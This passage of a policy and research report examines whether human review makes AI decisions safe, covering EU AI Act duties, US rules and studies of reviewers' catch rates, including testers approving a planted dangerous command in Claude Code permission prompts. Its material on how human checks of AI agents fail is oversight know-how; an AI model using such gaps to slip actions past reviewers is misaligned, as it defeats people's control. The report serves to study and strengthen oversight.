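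Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends only on whether the system's intended purpose is on the list. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification". The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, to help companies and authorities apply the Act consistently. If the fictional benefits office were in the EU and used its score to assess eligibility, the score would be on the list however carefully its caseworkers read the files.

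The provider then has to test the system before selling it or putting it into service. Article 9, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the tests to use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Suppose the supplier of the fraud score decides that no more than 5 of every 100 flags may fall on honest claimants. It then runs the program on past claims with known outcomes and finds that 9 of every 100 flags are wrong. Because the supplier set the threshold beforehand, it cannot decide after the test that 9 is acceptable.

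The supplier chooses the threshold, though. The article requires a suitable one but gives no number. For most of the uses in Annex III, the supplier also assesses its own compliance before sale, so no outside body has to check the choice the way the FDA checks a medical device.

Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, so the benefits office would receive at least some of the information it lacked.

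The usefulness of the declared figure depends on the measure. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent. A program that never flags anyone is right about the other 960, so it is 96% accurate even though it finds no fraud. A program that catches most of the fraud but also flags 50 honest people could have a lower overall accuracy. To judge either program, the office needs to know separately how many honest claimants it flags and how many fraudulent claims it misses. Article 15 leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

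Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has officially published for this purpose, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 the EU had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Providers therefore have little official guidance on how accurate a fraud score should be.

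If a system keeps learning after its release, Article 15 also requires the provider to reduce the risk that biased outputs shape its future inputs. Human review can create this problem. Suppose the fraud program learns from caseworkers' decisions, and a caseworker refuses an honest claimant because the score was high. The program would record the refusal as confirmed fraud and become more likely to flag similar people.

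### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

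This oversight is meant mainly for residual risks, so it is in addition to the testing. If the fraud score falls below its accuracy threshold, the supplier cannot compensate by giving caseworkers a better override button.

The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent and trained people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, so many of the most serious uses may have only one reviewer. The accuracy requirements apply whether or not the rule is lifted.

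Article 26 covers the deployer. The benefits office would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative;
- suspend the system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

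The office remains free to organise its own staff. Article 26 does not say how many claims one caseworker may handle in a day or require the office to count how many wrong flags its caseworkers correct. A caseworker with four minutes per file could still be fully qualified on paper. An authority might object that such a caseworker lacks the necessary support, but it could not cite a number in the law.

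Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, sees this as a basic weakness. Article 14 calls for a real human capability, but outsiders cannot see that capability in the output, so authorities can check only procedure, such as whether the office appointed and trained someone. Bauer also argues that the capability decays when the system performs well, much as Bainbridge's operators lost practice at running the plant. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, wants to fill the gap with contracts in which providers promise to pay if the human fallback fails.

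The first part of this criticism seems right about what the Act requires, but it overstates how hard the capability is to observe. An office could slip files with known errors into its caseworkers' queue and count how many of the errors they correct, and an authority could examine those counts. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 obliges anyone to run such a test.

The EDPS also warns that people may struggle to use their power to override a system. Its report cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. The pilots had limited information about the system and inadequate training, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Article 14 addresses part of this problem by requiring that overseers understand the system and be able to stop it. Only a test with a given group of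 overseers can establish whether they can do so in the time available.

### When a small task escapes the testing duties

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class, even though its purpose is listed in Annex III, if the system meets one of four conditions and does not profile people. The provider then avoids the duties on testing, accuracy and oversight. The Commission's draft interprets the conditions narrowly, on the basis that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

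One condition covers narrow procedural tasks. A program may sort school applications by the grade applied for, or convert scanned visa documents into text and mark exact duplicates. It may not label documents as "useful" or "less useful", or score them, because that involves a judgment about the case.

A system can also qualify if it improves the result of work a person has finished. For example, it might flag contradictions in a completed decision or link each conclusion to the evidence for it. It no longer qualifies if it proposes a substantially different answer. The Commission notes that legislators deliberately wrote "improve" rather than "review".

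The condition on *decision-making patterns* is the only one that mentions human review. It covers software such as a tool that compares a teacher's marks with that teacher's past grading and points out anomalies. The software's result may lead someone to change a completed assessment only after "proper human review". The Commission explains that this review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must weigh the software's result together with the evidence behind the original assessment. The software should also give information about a discrepancy, not just flag it.

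Finally, the exemption covers preparatory tasks. In a benefits office, exempt software could show a caseworker the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, but it could not produce a specific recommendation or evaluate the case. The Commission says software that does either plays a decisive role, even though a human operator makes the decision.

In the United States, the Cures Act allows some software to recommend a treatment for a particular patient without premarket review, but in the EU, under the Commission's reading of the preparatory condition, a recommendation about a particular person ends the exemption. This compares only the logic of the two rules, since medical devices mostly come under a different part of the AI Act.

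The fictional fraud score would not qualify for the exemption. It evaluates individual claims and profiles claimants by using personal data to predict their behaviour. A system in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever a reviewer does afterwards. Many tools that rank job applicants or score borrowers would fail for the same reason. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

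Human involvement can still help a provider's case indirectly. If caseworkers read every document and the program only files them, their work is evidence that the program's task is small. But the Commission says that a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement or by dividing the system into modules that each look minor. If the modules' combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

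The Commission acknowledges that exempt systems still carry some risk. Filing is a narrow procedural task, but a program that puts an honest claimant's wage slip in the wrong folder could cost that person money. The provider would not have to report how often this happens. Providers judge for themselves whether they meet a condition for exemption, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that providers must document this assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, which explains why the task is minor rather than how well the program performs it.

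### When the duties begin

Most of these requirements do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed them. The law is dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and was due to enter into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The high-risk rules now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators' reasons for the delay included the late standards and the slow creation of national bodies to supervise and assess compliance.

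If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules do not apply to it. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The Omnibus also softened a general duty that affects reviewers. The AI Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient *AI literacy*, meaning the skills to use AI in an informed way. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The stricter requirement in Article 26, that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained, remains but will not apply until the new dates.

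Until then, the main rule for an EU benefits office that buys a fraud score is the older Article 22 of the GDPR, which doesn't require anyone to declare how accurate the score is. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software but doesn't require evidence before sale.

### Government agencies, weapons and banks

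US federal agencies also have to combine testing with human oversight. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide for human oversight. If the system cannot meet these requirements, the agency should stop using it, although the agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

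The definition leaves some room for the benefits office's argument, because an agency could claim that a caseworker's own inquiries, not the score, were the principal basis for a refusal. As with SCHUFA, whether that claim held would depend on how closely the caseworkers follow the score in practice.

US weapons policy gives a clearer example, partly because an operator may have no time to correct a mistake. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, calls for weapons designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic testing. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, and it does not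 always require a person to approve each target.

Financial regulators have started to question the value of a "human in the loop", the industry's term for a person who checks or approves what a system does. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think it is more important for a firm to retain overall accountability than to review single outputs. That accountability gives a bank a reason to find out how often its software is wrong, but only if someone can later trace losses or unfair refusals to the software. The Bank of England also expects some direct evidence. Under principles that took effect in May 2024, banks that use internal models to calculate their capital should have those models independently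 validated.

| Rule | What human review excuses | Evidence still required | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The need for a special legal ground, and the right to human intervention, if the reviewer's part is meaningful | An impact assessment for high-risk processing; no set error rate | The organisation that decides; after SCHUFA, sometimes the score's supplier too |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The safeguards for automated decisions, and the extra limits on using sensitive data | An impact assessment for high-risk processing; no set error rate | The organisation that decides |
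| New York City, Local Law 144 | The audit, if the score does not outweigh or overrule other factors | For covered tools, a yearly audit of selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | The employer or employment agency, through an independent auditor |
| California's automated decision-making rules | The notice, opt-out and explanation duties, if the reviewer is competent and has authority | No set error rate | The business that uses the technology |
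| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 for Annex III) | Nothing | Tests against thresholds fixed in advance, and a declared level of accuracy; monitoring in use | The provider for tests and accuracy; the deployer for monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) exemption | Nothing by itself, though it can help to show that the system's task is minor | A documented assessment of why the system qualifies | The provider |
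| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Nothing, once the output is a principal basis for the decision | Testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring, unless waived | The federal agency |
| Directive 3000.09 | Nothing | Verification, validation and realistic testing | The Department of Defense |

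## How often do people catch AI errors?

The share of AI errors that people catch varies widely between studies, most of which are experiments where researchers planted errors and knew the right answers. Software testers caught about one dangerous command in seven. Radiologists caught between a fifth and just under half of the wrong ratings on mammograms, depending on their experience. Physicians and medical students caught 58% of wrong heart-sound readings, in a task where guessing would have caught half. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires organisations to count how many AI errors their reviewers correct.

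A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs they correct. Their *harmful override rate* is the share of correct outputs they change to wrong ones. These two rates and the AI system's error rate determine the *residual error*, which is the error rate of the final decisions.

Many studies report only how accurate the final decisions were, which can hide how many AI errors people corrected and how many new errors they introduced. Suppose a fraud program judges 80 of 100 claims correctly, and caseworkers' final decisions are also correct for 80. The caseworkers may have changed nothing, or they may have corrected 15 errors and introduced 15 others.

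### When the reviewer is better than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared the final performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, so the analysis doesn't show how often people caught AI errors or made results worse by overriding the AI.

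The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only the measured outcome mattered, it would have been better on average to use just the person or just the AI, depending on which performed better.

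People and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people were better at the task than the AI, but they did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. This supports Bainbridge's worry about asking an operator to supervise a machine that a company installed because it does the job better than the operator.

One of the experiments tested people on different tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. That is four points below the AI's own accuracy, so participants must have replaced at least four of its correct answers with wrong ones in every 100 cases, plus one more for each error they corrected. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of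 the AI's 27 errors in every 100 cases (63%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

Results also varied by type of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner by 0.27. A caseworker who accepts or rejects a fraud flag is doing this kind of task. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, combinations outperformed the better partner by 0.19. That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

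These averages are weak evidence about any particular office, because the experiments differed greatly. The standard is also demanding. Gaube and colleagues treat outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone as the highest of three levels of effective oversight, above detecting errors and taking over when a system fails. An agency that would otherwise decide without AI might be satisfied with outperforming its own staff, which the average combination of human and AI did.

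Later studies have found that doctors can fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The trial measured only final performance.

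*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* comes closer to measuring harmful overrides. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. On their own, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. With an AI that correctly flagged every severe case, they became faster and more consistent, but their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly. Most of the errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming, and the cardiologists kept making them despite the AI's correct prompts.

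The clearest figures on how often people catch AI errors come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

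Even when the AI's suggestion was right, the radiologists gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time. The AI's suggestions were right for 70% of the last 40 mammograms. Based on these figures, review by an inexperienced radiologist would have lowered accuracy to about 62%, and review by a very experienced one would have left it almost unchanged, at about 71%.

### A heart-sound program that gets worse

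Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers notice when a system that used to work well starts to fail. They published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in November under the title *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

The researchers recruited 48 people, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds, with a visual display of each, and classified them as normal or abnormal. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

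The researchers had edited the AI's answers. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the edited answers were right for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they classified the sound. The other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this technique *cognitive forcing*, and the researchers expected it to help people resist wrong advice.

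In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time and the AI was right 90% of the time, so participants must have changed some of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. The paper doesn't report how many, but its figures imply that they changed between 10% and 21% of the AI's right answers, depending on how often they caught the AI's one error.

By the fourth block, where every AI answer was wrong, participants' accuracy had fallen to 58%, meaning they caught 58% of the AI's errors. Those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%, and those who committed to their own answer first caught 52%. With only two possible answers, someone guessing at random would have caught about half.

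In the second, third and fourth blocks, participants were more accurate than the failing AI but less accurate than people without it. People gave up right answers after the AI contradicted them. The baseline for people without AI is the cognitive forcing group's first answers, given before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of those answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings probably don't explain the drop in participants' accuracy.

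Participants' confidence in their own judgment also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy may have led participants to doubt themselves rather than the system.

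The experiment is limited because participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, and because the mismatched displays make the last block hard to interpret. The system's accuracy also fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases, a far steeper decline than most real ones, yet most participants missed it. The researchers argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect such a failure because they can track results over many cases.

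### Wrong advice from a language model

Unlike a heart-sound program, which gives a one-word answer, a language model can give persuasive reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically.

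Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the original recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group graded the physicians' reasoning. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

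The trial measured physicians' final accuracy, not how often they caught errors. The second group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. This difference understates the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's advice was unaltered. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group was right in about 62% of the altered ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so even the 62% figure includes physicians who never saw the bad advice.

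*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made them much more likely to make an accurate decision, while incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. Whether AI support helps overall therefore depends on how often it is correct.

### Two cases where people did well

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and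 two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the AI procedure detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

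The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI procedure was not worse than standard screening by more than 20%, the margin the trial's designers had set.

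MASAI measured the final accuracy of a whole procedure. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught or how often they wrongly overruled it. It does show that radiologists using AI found more cancers than two radiologists without it. This matches the average result of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, in which people did better with AI than without it. The Swedish researchers also tested their procedure on tens of thousands of women and followed them for two years. A hospital that cites MASAI therefore has evidence of how well the procedure performs, in addition to having a radiologist involved.

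The second case comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The county gave them a program that computes a single risk score from hundreds of items of administrative data, and county guidelines strongly encouraged an investigation when the score was very high. For a time, the program miscalculated some of its inputs, including information about families' earlier contact with child welfare services.

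*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk-scoring program when its score had been miscalculated. The evidence comes from real work, where a mistake could leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation. The finding is close to a catch rate, but it covers only miscalculated scores, and a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child.

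The workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the correct records themselves, so they had information that did not depend on the score. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they also had enough autonomy to act on what they found. The heart-sound participants, by contrast, had little beyond the recording the AI had supposedly judged, and no way to get more information.

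The type of error probably mattered as well. A family's records can contradict a score calculated from the wrong history, but they would have looked consistent with a score that used the right data and gave too much weight to poverty, for example. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, who list four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. The hotline workers had the first two, but an exhausted overseer lacks the third, however good the records are.

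### More output than people can read

AI can produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

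The company reached its goal after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

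The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. This suggests that reviewers had limited capacity for careful review and handled the extra work by approving it. Among changes of similar size in the same month, AI-written code was no less likely than other code to get a human review, and it drew about 9% more comments.

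He and colleagues did not measure a catch rate because nobody knew which changes contained errors. Instead, they looked for signs of trouble afterwards. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps the code was good, or the automated reviewers caught problems people no longer looked for. But these measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, so they conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

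Open-source software shows a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with it. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap. Among "fleet operators", a group with much heavier automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In another sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review.

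Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three experts to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check them all, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge. The researchers didn't count how many grading errors the participants caught.

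Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command, or because they want something else.

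To find out whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

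Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People blocked only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

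Many users don't review an AI agent's individual commands. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

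### Do the proposed remedies work?

The AI Act emphasises training more than any other remedy, but 20 hours of it did not protect physicians from wrong advice in the Pakistani trial. Every participant had been trained, so the trial can't show whether training helped at all. Knowledge of the task itself seems more useful in some settings. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, although experience made no difference in the heart-sound study.

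Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. These results weaken the case for the Cures Act exemption, at least where the software cites no published guideline that a doctor could check.

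Asking people to form a view first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, and in the last block those who did so caught fewer errors than the others. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, so the technique may work for some tasks. The DWP goes further by never showing caseworkers the risk score. Schlicker and colleagues did not test that arrangement, but their participants' first answers stayed about as accurate while the AI deteriorated. Hiding the AI's answer would have protected those judgments in the later blocks, but it would also have withheld useful advice while the AI was still reliable.

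Warning people that the AI may be wrong in a particular case has shown some benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which averaged the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

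The trial measured the quality of the physicians' reasoning, not how many planted errors they caught, and it can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The traffic light may have mattered more, since participants in the heart-sound study also knew the system's advertised accuracy and still followed it when it failed. But a warning helps only if the other models detect the error. If they all make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. The remedy also works by giving the reviewer evidence of the output's reliability, which an organisation doesn't provide when it relies on review alone.

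Planting errors is mainly a way to measure how well reviewers catch them. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, the consultant Neely (2026) argues that any executive who cites human oversight as a safeguard should use this method. Neely offers no data, but Anthropic's test shows that the method is practical and can reveal a decline in reviewers' performance within a single session. None of these studies tested whether planted errors also make reviewers more alert. An organisation would have to make planted errors resemble real ones, since reviewers who catch obvious errors may still miss subtle ones. It would also have to ensure that planted errors never affect a real claimant or patient.

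### What experiments can't show about real work

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a typical product would be. The radiologists received wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms, and half of the altered set given to the Pakistani physicians contained errors. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases and a reviewer sees 20 cases a day, the reviewer meets an error about once every two weeks. Bainbridge's argument about vigilance suggests that people would catch a smaller share of errors under those conditions. Fatigue, time pressure and months of good results could lower that share further.

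In real work, people can also do things that laboratory studies often prevent, such as examine the patient or ask a colleague. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reported a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments, and found no detectable sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This is some evidence against blind copying, but the trial did not plant errors, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught them.

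People may also ignore a tool they would use in an experiment. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf describes an NHS trial in which the device did not significantly increase heart failure diagnoses overall, mainly because many doctors did not use it consistently.

The greatest difference between experiments and everyday use is that an experimenter knows the right answer. A benefits office usually knows only what its caseworkers decided, so it can't use its own records to work out how often they catch AI errors. It also can't safely assume that they catch errors at the same rate as radiologists or software testers.

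## How much testing can a reviewer save?

A reviewer can save an organisation some testing of its AI system, but only if the organisation tests the reviewer too. If the reviewer can only block harmful outputs, about 400 test cases can support a safety claim that would otherwise take about 3,000. Most or all of that saving disappears if the reviewer can also turn right answers into wrong ones. An untested reviewer saves no testing and adds two unknown error rates to the system's own.

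### The errors that remain after review

Let p be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and h the harmful override rate. Wrong final decisions come from two sources. The reviewer misses some of the AI's errors, which leaves p(1 − c), and spoils some of its right outputs, which adds (1 − p)h. The residual error, e, is the sum:

e = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)h

Suppose the caseworkers in the fictional benefits office correct half of the fraud score's errors but wrongly overturn 5% of its correct results. If the score is wrong about 100 of 1,000 claims, 50 of those errors remain and the caseworkers add 45 by overturning 5% of the other 900 results. The final error rate is 9.5%, slightly better than the score's 10%. If the score is wrong about only 20 of the 1,000 claims, 10 errors remain and the caseworkers add 49. The final error rate is 5.9%, nearly three times the score's 2%.

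Review lowers the error rate only if the errors it corrects, pc, outnumber the errors it introduces, (1 − p)h. This gives the break-even condition:

c/h > (1 − p)/p

These caseworkers have a c/h of 10. When the score is wrong 10% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so they narrowly meet the condition. When the score is wrong 2% of the time, the right-hand side is 49 and they fall far short. They do more harm than good once the score's error rate falls below about 9.1%. To help at a 2% error rate, they would have to spoil no more than about 1% of right results while still catching half of the wrong ones.

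Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, derived the same formula for radiologists who read mammograms with a program that marks suspicious areas, although they applied it only to missed cancers. They pointed out that improving the program can't bring the error rate below h, because the readers would still get that share of the cases wrong even if the program never made a mistake.

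A high catch rate doesn't guarantee that review improves accuracy. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) used data from seven clinical studies to count how often doctors corrected an AI's errors and how often they changed its right answers to wrong ones. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 203 of a simulated AI's 306 errors, or 66%, but they also changed 249 of its 1,242 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. Doctors judging video clips of bowel lesions corrected only 42% of an AI's errors, yet accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, because that AI was wrong more often and the doctors rejected only 5.5% of its right answers.

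A reviewer who overrides the AI only when certain, and whose certainty is always justified, can't make matters worse, so h is zero. This is the exception to a result that Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They studied people and algorithms whose stated probabilities are accurate on average, and showed that any fixed rule for combining two such predictions will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it practically always follows the same one.

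An office that has measured p but not c or h knows little about how often its final decisions are wrong. Suppose the score is wrong 1% of the time, and the office knows only that its caseworkers probably catch between 14% and 65% of errors and change between 0% and 20% of right results to wrong ones. These ranges are similar to those in published experiments. The final error rate could be from 0.35% to about 21%.

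The formula also counts every error equally and treats review as free. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes the cost of a review and the loss from an error. Review is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate exceeds the error rate after review by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. If a review costs £2, an error costs £100 and 1% of reviewed items are still wrong, review is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than 3% of the time.

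### How many clean cases a safety claim needs

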